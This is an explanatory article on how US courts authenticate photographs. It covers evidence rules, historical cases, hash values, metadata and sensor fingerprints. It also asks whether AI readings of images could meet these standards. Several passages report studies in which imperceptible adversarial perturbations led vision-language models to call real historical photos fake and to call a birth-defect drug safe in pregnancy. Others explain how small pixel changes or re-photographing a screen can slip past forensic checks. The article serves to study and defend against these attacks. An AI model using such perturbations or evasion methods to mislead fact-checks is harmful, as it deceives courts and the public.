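# Authenticating photographs in court, and whether AI fact-checks of subtly altered images could meet the same standard

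## What does a court ask before it accepts a photograph?

Authenticating an item of evidence means showing that it is what the party offering it says it is. A party must do this before a jury can see a photograph, and a judge decides whether the showing is good enough. In US federal courts, the requirement comes from Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which have been in force since 1975. The states have their own rules, which often follow the federal wording closely. People now also ask AI models whether photographs are real, and changes to an image that no viewer would notice can make a model's answer wrong.

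Suppose a delivery truck and a car collide at an intersection, and a bystander takes a photograph that shows the truck well past the stop line. The car's driver sues the trucking company and offers the photograph as evidence, and the bystander is ready to testify that she took it and that it shows how the intersection looked. But someone has altered the pixels in the lawyers' copy so slightly that the judge, the jury and both lawyers see the same picture she took. The trucking company's lawyer gives this copy to an AI model and asks whether the photograph is genuine, and the model labels it fake.

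The accident is invented, but AI models do fail in this way. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) subtly altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the Japanese surrender of 1945, and asked six AI models whether the pictures were authentic. The share of answers describing the event as fake ranged from 37.5% to 100%, depending on the model. An attentive viewer could notice some of the alterations at high resolution, so the example of a courtroom in which nobody sees any difference is simplified.

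Three terms recur from here on.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. People use VLMs for forensic analysis and for spotting misinformation. But Vice, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) that developers have not explicitly optimized them for such work.

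An *AI reading* is a VLM's output about an image. It can be a description (a truck past a stop line), a person's name, or a verdict on whether the image is genuine, as in the crash case.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixels that makes a model misperceive the image. Vice and colleagues used such changes to get vision language models to label real images as generated and generated images as real. People can hardly see the changes, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) warns that users may therefore trust an answer without knowing it was manipulated.

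### Four questions and who answers them

In law, the party offering an item is its *proponent*, and the party objecting to it is the *opponent*. Each item has its own proponent and opponent, so a party can hold both roles in one trial. The car's driver is the proponent of the photograph. If the trucking company offers the AI reading in reply, the company becomes the proponent of that reading and has to do the proving.

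| Question | What the court wants to know | Who answers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the item bear on a fact that matters in the case? | Judge | Any tendency to make that fact more or less probable |
| Authentication | Is the item what its proponent says it is? | Judge screens, jury decides | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to say yes |
| Reliability | Does the method behind a statement or output produce correct results? | Judge | More likely than not |
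| Weight | How far should the jury believe the item? | Jury | None |

Courts rarely exclude a crash photograph as irrelevant. Under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and a picture of a truck past the stop line plainly does. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. That power probably matters more for the AI reading than for the photograph, because jurors can judge a photograph for themselves but not a machine's one-line verdict.

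Authentication has a low threshold. Rule 901(a) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims. The rule lists ten examples of such evidence, and the first is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the bystander. Her testimony that she took the picture and that it shows the intersection as she saw it is ordinarily enough to put the photograph before the jury.

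The threshold is low. Suppose the judge thinks there is only a 40% chance that the bystander is telling the truth. Under Rule 901(a), the judge still admits the photograph if a jury could reasonably believe the bystander. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that, on questions of this type, a judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, describes the test in those terms.

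The jury then considers the same question and may answer it differently. The US Code's *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions* (2010) reprints the drafters' notes, which explain this division between judge and jury. Some evidence proves nothing unless a further fact is true. A spoken warning gives a person notice only if the person heard it, and a letter counts as Y's admission only if Y wrote or authorized it. According to the notes, letting judges alone settle such facts would greatly restrict the jury's role and in some cases virtually destroy it. So the judge checks that there is enough evidence to support the fact, and the jury decides after both sides have presented their evidence. A crash photograph is this kind of evidence because it proves something about a particular crash only if it shows that crash. The committee comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with the state's version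 of Rule 104 describes the same division and names Rule 901 as a specific application.

Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017) write in *Authenticating Digital Evidence* that the evidence supporting authenticity must itself be admissible, a condition that Rule 901(a) does not state. That makes sense if the jury has the final decision on authenticity, because it can consider only the evidence the judge admits. A lawyer with a doubtful photograph therefore cannot use a VLM's verdict of "genuine" to support it before the jury unless the verdict is itself admissible.

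Reliability is a separate question with a higher threshold. An ordinary photograph that comes in through an eyewitness hardly raises it, because nobody has used a special method to draw a conclusion. It comes up when, say, an engineer calculates the truck's speed from skid marks in the picture, or when a party offers a machine's output as proof that what it states is true. For expert testimony, which Rule 702 governs, the judge alone decides whether the method is sound. This is a Rule 104(a) question, and here the judge must actually be persuaded. The proponent has to show that the method is more likely than not reliable, a threshold that lawyers call a *preponderance of the evidence* and that the Supreme Court fixed for Rule 104(a) questions in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The judge at 40%, who had to let the photograph through, has to keep the engineer out. (Rule 901(b)(9) also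 mentions systems that produce accurate results, but it belongs to the authentication rule and carries the lower threshold.)

When a judge decides a Rule 104(a) question, such as whether a method works, the rules of evidence do not bind the court, except those on privilege. The judge can therefore read affidavits and hearsay that the jury will never see.

After the judge admits an item, the jury decides how much weight to give it. Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to put evidence about that weight before the jury. The trucking company can bring out that the bystander is a friend of the car's driver, or that she took the picture after someone had moved the truck. Jurors have no threshold to apply and can believe as much of the item as they find believable. In a trial without a jury, the judge also decides the weight.

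Courts confuse these questions, and their mistakes tend to make evidence easier to admit. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many courts and litigants treated the requirements of Rule 702 as matters of weight for the jury, which is why a 2023 amendment wrote the preponderance standard into that rule. The committee also found courts that had mistaken ordinary admissibility requirements for "conditions" and applied the easier test. Either mistake would matter a good deal for an AI reading, because a judge who admits one and leaves the jury to decide how far to trust the model has skipped the reliability question.

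Apart from those on privilege, the federal rules do not apply to grand juries, search warrants, sentencing or bail decisions. At those stages, a false AI reading could reach a decision-maker without passing any of the tests in the table.

### The 2026 proposal to amend Rule 104

The text of Rule 104(a) states no standard of proof, so the preponderance standard comes from case law. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published on August 14, proposes adding a sentence that would require the proponent to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance unless the rules provide otherwise. The change would make no difference to a judge who already follows *Bourjaily*, but it is meant for judges and lawyers who have been unsure which standard applies.

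The second half of the proposal rewrites Rule 104(b), the source of the "conditional relevance" idea behind the letter and the spoken warning. The drafters think this idea confuses people, since nearly all evidence is relevant only if some other fact holds. They would replace it with a single test for all relevance questions, which is whether the jury could reasonably find that the item bears on the case. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, expects the old concept to be gone soon. That may be right, but as of early December 2026 the proposal is still open for public comment, which closes on February 15, 2027. The Advisory Committee can then revise or withdraw it. If it survives, the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress does not step in, it takes effect on December 1, 2028.

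Photographs would keep their low threshold. The note accompanying the proposed amendment lists Rule 901 among the rules with a lower standard, which it says suits questions that a jury can answer as well as a judge, with little or no risk that the evidence will mislead the jury. Whether a bystander is lying about where she stood is such a question, because jurors can judge it as well as anyone else. They are less able to judge whether a neural network has analyzed an image incorrectly. They would look at the crash photograph, see nothing wrong with it, and be unable to tell why the network's result differed from their own judgment.

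### The photograph and the AI reading

The crash case therefore contains two items of evidence, which need different proof. One side offers the photograph to show the intersection after the collision, and the other offers the AI reading to show that the image is fake. **The photograph can be authentic even if the AI reading says otherwise**, and VLMs sometimes also pass generated pictures as real.

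The word "authentic" can blur this, because it also applies to the reading. The trucking company's lawyer could prove beyond any doubt that a screenshot shows the answer the model gave. The screenshot would be authentic even though the answer was wrong, because whether an answer is correct is a question of reliability, not authentication.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules makes much the same distinction among the problems AI creates for courts. It separates output that everyone acknowledges came from AI, which may be unreliable, from deepfakes, which are inauthentic because someone passes off synthetic or altered media as genuine. In the crash case, the bystander's picture is real and the model's output needs testing, although the word "fake" makes the dispute sound like one about deepfakes.

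Somebody altered the lawyers' copy, and whether it is still authentic depends on what the proponent claims about it. If the proponent claims that it shows the intersection as the bystander saw it, her testimony supports that as well as it did before, because the alteration changed nothing that a person would notice in the scene. If the proponent claims that it is the exact file her phone saved, that claim is false.

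When someone has altered an image to steer a model's answer, a verdict of "altered" is no evidence that the model can detect alterations. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT an altered moon-landing photograph, and it answered that the image appeared altered or synthetic. The trucking company might argue that this answer was right, since the image had been altered, but the model had not caught the tampering. It gave that answer because the researchers had chosen "fake news" as the idea the image should convey to a model. With the same technique and a different target, they got five other models to call an acne drug that causes severe birth defects safe to take during pregnancy.

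## How did courts come to accept photographs, on film and then as digital files?

American courts admit a photograph in two ways. Usually a witness who knows the scene swears that the picture is a fair and accurate portrayal of it, as the bystander would in the crash case. If nobody saw the scene, the party offering the photograph can show instead that the camera system produces accurate pictures, an approach lawyers call the *silent witness* theory. Both approaches predate digital photography, and courts still use them for digital files.

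### Early trust and early tricks

Lawyers in the United States began using photographs as evidence in the 1850s, and at first hardly anyone objected. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010) traces the first American precedent to *Luco v. United States* (1859), in which the Supreme Court examined photographs of seals and signatures and concluded that those on a land grant were forged.

Some judges came to trust photographs a great deal. In 1874, Pennsylvania's chief justice, Daniel Agnew, reasoned that a camera forms images by the same laws as the eye, so a court could accept without proof that photography produces correct likenesses. Georgia's chief justice, James Jackson, went further in 1882, when he approved the use of a photograph of a murdered man's slashed throat. "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun," he wrote (quoted in Siegel, 2011, *The Similitude of the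 Wound*).

But photographers had been faking pictures almost from the start, and one of them, William Mumler, had already ended up in court. He sold portraits in which a faint spirit appeared beside the living sitter. His first ghost was probably an accident. According to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, he had reused a photographic plate without cleaning it properly, and it still held traces of an earlier portrait.

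In 1869, the New York authorities charged Mumler with fraud. The American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery* describes a preliminary hearing with seven days of testimony and argument. Scott recounts on Oxford University Press's blog that photographers who testified against Mumler named nine ways to fake a spirit, including double exposure. One of them, Abraham Bogardus, submitted a portrait he had faked of the showman P. T. Barnum with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln. The prosecution also showed that a "spirit" in several of Mumler's pictures was a living person.

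The judge dropped the charges against Mumler, though he admitted he was "morally convinced that trickery and fraud were used". A disgusted photographer quoted those words in a complaint from the time, *Mumler and Henry Newton's Photographic Association*. According to Connecticut College, the prosecution failed largely because nobody could show which trick Mumler had used.

The hearing set no rule about admitting photographs, because the question was whether the prosecution could prove that Mumler had defrauded his customers. Still, the judge faced a problem that arises whenever someone challenges a picture. The nine methods proved that a trick could have produced the ghosts, but not how Mumler had produced them.

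### The witness who vouches for the picture

By the 1880s, American courts had settled on a compromise, treating a photograph like a map or diagram that a witness uses to explain what she saw. A person had to vouch for the picture, and the other side could cross-examine that person. John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise shaped American evidence law, wrote that a photograph was "mere waste paper" without a person's credibility behind it.

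Historians differ somewhat on why courts chose this rule. Carter thinks judges were responding to faked photographs, which worried them more as the 1880s went on. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin puts more emphasis on the opposite fear in *The Image of Truth*, her 1998 history of photographic evidence. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes her argument that a photograph as accurate as its admirers believed could take over the jury's job and make witnesses less important. Judges kept the new technology under control by applying their existing rules for diagrams to it. The two explanations are compatible, because questioning a witness helps guard against photographs that are false as well as those that are too persuasive.

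The requirement became easy to meet. In an 1888 Connecticut railroad case, the party offering photographs brought in the photographer to vouch for their accuracy and a surveyor to identify the points of view. Mnookin notes on the University of Virginia teaching page *Photographic Evidence* that the witness can now be anyone familiar with what the picture shows, so the bystander's passenger could vouch for the crash photograph as well as the bystander could.

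In its strict form, the theory treats a photograph only as an illustration of the witness's testimony, with no value of its own. Cheng calls this an intellectual embarrassment that gets things backwards, because people often believe the witness because of the picture. Lawyers and jurors seem to have long given photographs more weight than the theory allows. By the end of the 19th century, Siegel writes, photographs were officially grouped with maps and sketches, but in practice people often used them as independent proof.

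### The silent witness

Security cameras made the theory unworkable for some pictures. When a camera in a closed bank records a burglary that no witness saw, no one can swear that the recording matches the event. X-rays raise the same problem, since the doctor who reads one has never seen the bone itself.

Courts responded with the silent witness theory. Cheng explains that under this theory, a court can admit a picture as evidence in its own right if the proponent shows that the process that created it was sufficiently reliable. He cites *State v. Reeves*, in which South Dakota's supreme court set out requirements for video in 2021. Rule 901(b)(9) is the matching example in the federal rules.

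In *Dolan v. State*, a 1999 Florida sexual battery case, prosecutors offered still pictures from a store's security video. The court accepted them after testimony about the type of security system, how the film was placed in the camera and how the camera worked. A forensic analyst then explained how he had enhanced the stills and established that nobody had edited them.

Courts still admit some surveillance footage based on an ordinary witness's testimony. In *State v. Melendez* (2009), a drug-sale case, the camera operator had watched the images as he recorded them. Connecticut's supreme court held that his testimony was enough to authenticate the unmodified video, because it was the same footage he had seen.

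### Digital files and enhanced images

Digital cameras and editing software made alteration cheaper and harder to spot. Digital cameras also eliminated the negative, which a suspicious lawyer could once ask to compare with the print. Courts did not adopt the proposal of some American legal scholars in the 1990s to exclude every digital photograph unless the party offering it could prove its accuracy beyond dispute. The Federal Rules of Evidence already counted any printout that accurately reflects the stored data as an "original". Carter, writing in 2010, found no significant case in which anyone had challenged the admissibility of an ordinary digital photograph.

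Software-enhanced images, however, can show details that no witness saw at the scene, so a witness has nothing to compare them to. Connecticut's supreme court dealt with this problem in *State v. Swinton* (2004), in an opinion by Justice Joette Katz.

Much of the case against Alfred Swinton, charged with a 1991 murder in Hartford, depended on bite marks on the victim's body. Prosecutors offered two sets of computer images. Timothy Palmbach, a state forensic official, made one set by running an autopsy photograph through a program called Lucis. He testified that an average photograph contains about 255 layers of contrast and that the eye can distinguish at most 32. Lucis makes fine differences visible by letting a user select a narrow range of contrast. A chemistry professor made the other set, using Adobe Photoshop to lay images of Swinton's teeth over photographs of the bite mark.

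The prosecutors argued that an enhanced photograph was simply a reproduction, and that the usual "fair and accurate" testimony was enough. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, the court disagrees. Enlarging a photograph makes its details bigger, but this enhancement revealed parts of the image that people previously could not see. The court therefore required a witness who knew enough about the computer process to answer questions about it, and it took six factors from an evidence treatise to guide judges:

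1. The field accepts the computer equipment as standard and competent, and the equipment was in good working order.
2. Qualified people operated the computer.
3. They followed proper procedures in putting information in and getting it out.
4. They used a reliable software program.
5. They programmed and operated the equipment correctly.
6. A witness identifies the exhibit as the output in question.

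The court called these factors guideposts, and a judge can give some more weight than others. The court accepted the Lucis images. Palmbach had made them himself, and he repeated the enhancement for the jury on a laptop and set the results beside the original photographs. He had also tested the program on a photograph of a bite whose source he knew, one that the prosecution's dental expert, Constantine Karazulas, had made on his own arm.

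The court held that the trial judge should have excluded the Photoshop overlays, but it upheld the conviction. Karazulas presented the overlays, but he had no experience with the program and had spent seven or eight hours watching the professor use it. When asked how the software made the teeth look transparent, he told the trial judge, "Judge, you got me." The prosecutors argued that the overlays had to be authentic because they combined an authentic photograph with authentic dental molds. The court rejected that argument because accurate inputs do not guarantee an accurate output.

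Swinton was innocent. DNA tests in 2014 and 2015 found another man's DNA on swabs from the bite marks, according to *Alfred Swinton*, by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. He was exonerated on March 1, 2018, the organization reports in *Connecticut Man Exonerated After Serving 16 Years for a 1991 Murder*. A defense dentist had told the jury that the pictures were too blurry for a match and that computer enhancement made the match look better than it was. Katz later discussed the case in the article *Junk Science and the Evolution of Criminal Convictions*.

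The six factors concern the computer process. They give a judge a way to ask whether Lucis distorted the photograph, but they leave open whether a dentist can identify a person from marks in skin. **A sound process for producing an image does not make a conclusion drawn from that image sound.**

Three years after *Swinton*, Paul Grimm, a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, wrote a broad survey of electronic evidence in *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007). According to *Chief U.S. Magistrate Judge Grimm Provides Detailed Analysis of Evidentiary Issues*, both sides had asked for judgment without a trial, and Grimm turned both down because neither had supported its motion with admissible evidence, though they were free to try again. The ruling went no further, so his discussion of photographs is guidance that no court has to follow.

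Grimm divided digital photographs into originals, conversions from film and enhanced images. An original, like a film photograph, needs only a witness who knows the scene and can say that the picture portrays it fairly and accurately. For a conversion, a witness must explain how the film picture became a file. Grimm used an example from the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried to show why enhancement is harder. A shadow in a photograph hides the name of the company that made a dangerous product, and software removes the shadow to reveal the name. A witness who never saw the name on the product cannot confirm that the revealed name is correct, so the party offering the image must prove that the enhancement process is accurate.

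### Why possible tampering rarely keeps a picture out

If the trucking company's lawyer argues only that anyone with a laptop could have moved the truck in the crash photograph, and has no evidence that anyone did, the judge will almost certainly admit the picture. The mere possibility of alteration normally affects only how much weight the picture gets.

Part of the reason is that excluding everything that might be false would leave courts with very little evidence. Someone could have altered almost any photograph, letter or recording, and witnesses can lie. The jury, which has the final say, can also hear the bystander cross-examined.

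Forgery was also rare. Cheng describes people's trust in a kind of evidence as a base rate, a starting estimate of how often such evidence is genuine. That estimate depends partly on how hard the evidence is to forge. A good fake photograph used to take special software, expertise and many hours of work, and people could spot most of the bad ones. Courts could therefore reasonably presume that a photograph was genuine until someone gave a reason to doubt it.

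Judges have not applied the policy uniformly to computer records. In *Lorraine*, Grimm compared two rulings. In *United States v. Meienberg*, a federal appeals court held that doubts about the accuracy of printouts from a state database affected only their weight. In *In re Vee Vinhnee*, a bankruptcy appeals panel approved the exclusion of a credit card company's records because the company had not shown that the records were unchanged since it stored them. The panel wanted to know who could get into the database and how the system logged changes. Grimm thought more courts had taken the lenient approach, but he advised lawyers to prepare for the strict one.

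The policy also applies only when alteration is merely possible. Once the proponent concedes that someone processed the image, the process itself needs proof, as in *Swinton*. And if the opponent has evidence of tampering, such as a forensic examination of the file or a mismatched hash value, the judge has more than a possibility to consider.

Critics object that the policy suited a time when convincing alterations took skill, whereas AI tools can now produce a fake in seconds. The policy relies on jurors to spot fakes, but psychologists have found that people cannot reliably detect deepfakes and overestimate their ability to do so. Jurors who have watched a fake video may also find it hard to disregard, even after learning that it is fake. Some critics want the judge to be persuaded that a suspect recording is genuine before the jury sees it. Grimm himself, with Maura Grossman, has proposed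 a stricter test for suspected fakes.

Cheng thinks the existing rules will be adequate. He argues that as fakes become common, jurors will trust pictures less and look harder at the people who vouch for them. He concedes that jurors who know little about deepfakes may make mistakes in the meantime, but jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and courts mostly handle that with cross-examination and expert testimony.

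His answer works better for the bystander's photograph than for the bank's security video. If jurors stop trusting pictures, the bystander can still testify to what she saw, but nobody can do that for a recording of events that no one witnessed. Cheng suggests that better detection, or cryptographic markers that phones add to their pictures, might preserve some trust in images. Recordings admitted under the silent witness theory would depend on that trust more than photographs that a witness can vouch for.

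### What a witness or a process has to supply

A witness can vouch only for what she can compare with her own memory. A bystander who remembers a truck and a stop line at an intersection can check a photograph of it against that memory. She cannot check the pixel values, but the jury ordinarily does not need them. Someone who never saw the intersection cannot make the comparison, however closely he studies the photograph.

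Without such a witness, somebody has to know how the process can fail. In *Swinton*, the court quoted a list of eight places where computer evidence can go wrong: the underlying information, its entry into the computer, the hardware, the software, the execution of the program's instructions, the output, the security system and the user. A lawyer can ask a qualified witness about each.

The court accepted the enhanced photograph even though Palmbach had seen no published error rate for Lucis and did not know how its algorithm sorted the layers of contrast. He had tested the program on a known bite, and he could show the original photograph next to the enhanced one so that jurors could look for differences. If the program had produced only a verdict, with no picture to compare, the missing error rate would have been much harder to excuse.

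## How can a court tell whether an image file has been altered?

If an examiner recorded a photograph's hash value when she first copied it, a court can tell almost for certain whether the file has changed since then. For anything that happened earlier, the court must rely on indirect evidence, such as who had the file, what data the camera stored with it, and any traces of editing in the pixels. Indirect evidence can't prove that nobody altered the picture, but several kinds together can show that alteration is very unlikely.

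*Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025), a guide for forensic laboratories by the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), distinguishes a file's *integrity* from whether the picture truly represents the scene. A file has integrity if it is complete and unchanged since someone acquired it, so a photograph that was forged before the police copied it can still have integrity.

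### Chain of custody

The chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Under ISO/IEC 27037, the international standard for collecting and preserving digital evidence, it should show who accessed the item, when and where, and who was responsible for any unavoidable change. For the crash photograph, a good record would start at the bystander's phone and cover the message in which she sent the picture, the lawyer's computer and any copy that went to an expert.

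Such a record narrows down who could have altered the file and when, but it can't rule out that one of those people did. It also often starts late, because a picture may sit on someone's phone for months before a lawyer sees it. Courts generally treat a gap in the record as affecting how much weight the picture gets as evidence, rather than whether it is admitted.

A memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes two rulings from early 2026 in which custody of the evidence mattered. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino claimed that someone had inserted words he never said into police and casino recordings. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add audio or video to its recordings, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files. The judge watched the footage, found no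 sign of alteration and rejected the claim, because the man offered only his own belief in response.

New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. It held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority noted that a party who had had custody of them had technical skills. It gave little weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and the real room, because forgers often start from real footage. A dissenting judge objected that this was surmise, since nobody had shown that the party had faked anything. The ruling is stricter than the usual policy on possible tampering, and it suggests that some judges will now want to know more about who held a file.

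### Hash values and Rule 902(14)

SHA-256, a method standardized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 value of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the H, which changes a single bit, produces a value that begins with 185f8db3.

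Suppose an examiner copies the crash photograph from the bystander's phone on Monday and writes down the file's SHA-256 hash. The picture has 12 million pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. On Tuesday, someone changes these 36 million values by at most 8 levels each, so a value of 120 ends up between 112 and 128. Nobody notices the change by looking at the picture. But when the examiner computes the hash again on Wednesday, it no longer matches, and the court knows that this is not the file she copied. If she kept her own copy, she can subtract one picture from the other to see exactly which pixels changed.

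A hash mismatch doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. The hash also changes when a messaging app recompresses the picture, or when someone adds a caption to the file's metadata without changing any pixels.

Now suppose someone altered the file on Sunday, before the examiner computed her first hash. Every later check will still match, because she computed that hash from the altered file. **A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the first hash was computed.** Where she keeps the hash also matters, because someone who can replace both the photograph and the recorded hash can make an altered file pass.

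Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has let a party authenticate data copied from a device, storage medium or file without calling a witness. Instead, a qualified person certifies in writing that a "process of digital identification", usually a hash comparison, authenticates the copy. According to an article on the legal commentary website JD Supra, the copy must have the same hash value as the original, and the certificate removes the need for costly expert testimony at trial. The companion Rule 902(13), reprinted in Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, applies to records that an electronic process generates.

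The party using the certificate must give advance notice. As *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* explains, this gives the other side time to challenge the certificate before trial, and the other side can still raise other objections, such as hearsay or relevance. The certificate covers only the copying, so if the phone already held an altered picture, an honest examiner can still certify a perfect copy of it.

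### Metadata and the phone itself

Metadata are data that a device or program stores in a file alongside the picture. A phone typically records its make and model, the date and time, the camera settings and sometimes the GPS coordinates. Editing programs often add their own names. Many files also contain a thumbnail, which may still show the original picture if someone carelessly changed only the main one.

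A file's metadata can expose a false account of a photograph. If a party says a picture dates from March, but the file names a phone model that first went on sale the following September, either the date or the metadata is wrong. But free software can rewrite any of these fields, and many apps delete them when a picture is sent or posted. SWGDE warns that metadata can be limited, absent or altered. Consistent metadata therefore support a photograph's authenticity only modestly, and missing metadata are little evidence for or against it.

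Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, argues in a 2026 Forbes article that a phone is harder to fake than an image file. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules memo quotes the article at length. In his more than sixteen years of experience, examining the source device has held up better than any other method. On the phone, a photograph sits in a camera roll among thousands of others. The file names run in sequence, and the operating system logs which app created each file and when, so a forger would have to make all of these records agree.

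Someone can get around even this method by photographing an AI-generated image on a monitor, because the phone will store the result as a new photograph with genuine metadata. Daniel says an experienced examiner can often, but not always, find traces of the trick.

### Compression, lighting and noise

An expert who has only the file can look for parts of the picture that don't fit the rest. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each block. If someone pastes in a piece of another photograph, the piece may have a different block pattern from the area around it.

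SWGDE illustrates this with a hypothetical laboratory that receives a series of images from the police. Most show no sign of this compression, but a large part of one image has the telltale blocks. The light in that part comes from the wrong direction, the person in it is the wrong size for the scene, and the blur doesn't match the rest of the picture. The analyst concludes that someone probably manipulated the image, and a second examiner reviews the work independently.

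The guide also acknowledges that a trained examiner may miss a manipulation in a single image, so it recommends examining a series of pictures of the same subject, which a court often won't have. An examiner who finds nothing can say that manipulation is unlikely but can't rule it out. SWGDE calls the examination of scene content subjective, gives no overall error rate, and tells examiners not to state numerical probabilities without proper research behind them. Detection software has not solved the problem either. According to Daniel, NIST has concluded that no detection method is reliable on its own across different kinds of content and attack.

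An alteration that changes pixel values by at most 8 levels would be hard for such an expert to detect. It leaves the lighting, shadows and sizes of objects as they were, so studying the scene would reveal nothing. It does add a faint pattern to the noise, which a statistical test might detect. But saving the picture again as a JPEG could weaken that pattern and would give the whole image the same new grid of compression blocks.

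### The sensor fingerprint

No two camera sensors respond to light in exactly the same way. Small manufacturing flaws make one pixel read slightly high and its neighbor slightly low, and these errors stay the same from picture to picture. Examiners call the pattern *photo-response non-uniformity* (PRNU) and use it to link a photograph to a particular camera. The usual model is:

image = scene + scene × fingerprint + noise

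The scene is the brightness that a perfect sensor would record. The fingerprint is a small positive or negative number for each pixel, and the noise is everything random. A pixel with a fingerprint value of 0.01 reads 1% too high, so it records 202 instead of 200 in a bright sky and 50.5 instead of 50 in a shadow. The fingerprint is very weak in dark pictures, so the analyst in another of SWGDE's examples checks the brightness first.

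To estimate the fingerprint, an examiner takes a set of pictures with the camera in question. Software smooths each picture to remove the noise and then subtracts the smoothed version from the original. What remains, the *residual*, is mostly random noise with a faint trace of the fingerprint. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, give the standard formula for combining the residuals. For each pixel,

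$$\text{fingerprint} \approx \frac{\sum (\text{residual} \times \text{smoothed value})}{\sum (\text{smoothed value})^2}$$

where the sums run over all the pictures. Suppose a pixel has smoothed values of 200 and 100 in two pictures, and residuals of 2.5 and 0.5. The estimate is (2.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100) / (200² + 100²), or 550 / 50,000, which is 0.011. The brighter picture counts for more because it carries more of the fingerprint. Over twenty or more pictures, much of the random noise averages out.

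To test the disputed photograph, the examiner uses software to compute the photograph's residual and to estimate how the camera's fingerprint should appear in it, by multiplying the fingerprint by the picture. The software then calculates the correlation between these two patterns by multiplying them pixel by pixel and averaging the products. If the camera took the photograph, the high spots in both patterns tend to coincide, and the correlation is clearly positive.

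To see how high a correlation could arise by chance, the software shifts one pattern sideways and up or down, by every possible number of pixels, and repeats the calculation each time. The shifted patterns should not match. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{correlation with no shift})^2}{\text{average of }(\text{correlation with a shift})^2}$$

with a minus sign if the unshifted correlation is negative. The software leaves the smallest shifts out of the average. Examiners declare a match if the score exceeds a threshold, and the literature often uses 60.

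Much of the method's standing in court comes from one large test. According to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024), the test covered 1,053,580 photographs from the website Flickr, taken with about 6,896 cameras of more than 150 models. Goljan, Fridrich and Filler published the test in 2009 and reported that the method missed about 2.4% of true matches and produced a false match in fewer than 1 in 40,000 comparisons.

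Phones have since become much harder to tell apart because they process pictures heavily, which can leave a pattern shared by every phone of the same model. Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones, comparing each picture only with phones of the same model and software version. They set the threshold so that 5% of the comparisons with a wrong phone counted as matches, and measured how many true matches the test found. They also tried an adjusted score, which subtracts the average score the same picture gets with the other phones in its group.

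| Phone | Threshold for the standard score | True matches found, standard score | True matches found, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 719 to 1,802 | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max, three software versions | 213 to 1,527 | 11.2% to 32.5% | 77.5% to 93.8% |

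All of these thresholds are far above 60. An examiner who used the customary threshold would have wrongly matched at least 5% of the comparisons in every group, so the error rate from 2009 can't be assumed to apply to a new phone. The results for the adjusted score indicate that the individual fingerprint is still present under the shared pattern. But Loison and colleagues say their method isn't ready for real cases. They had at most six phones per group, a false-match rate of 5% is too high for forensic work, and the method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates, which in a criminal case could amount to assuming the suspect's guilt.

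Other shared patterns cause false matches. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports diagonal patterns shared by several Galaxy models. It also cites work by Butora and Bas, who traced many false matches among more traditional digital cameras to Adobe's software for developing raw images. An opponent can therefore ask whether the examiner tested other phones of the same model, and whether anyone had processed the picture with such software.

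Even a correct match shows only which sensor took the picture. Suppose the random noise in the crash photograph's residual has a standard deviation of 3 levels, and someone moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels in a pattern unrelated to the fingerprint. If all of that change ends up in the residual, the variance of the noise rises from 9 to 73, and the score falls by a factor of about eight. A score of 1,000 would drop to about 120, still twice the customary threshold, so the test would correctly identify the bystander's phone but miss the alteration.

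Examiners can also check each part of a picture separately for the fingerprint, because an area pasted in from elsewhere lacks it. This could reveal that someone had moved the truck, but it is less likely to reveal a faint change spread over the whole image.

### Signed provenance records

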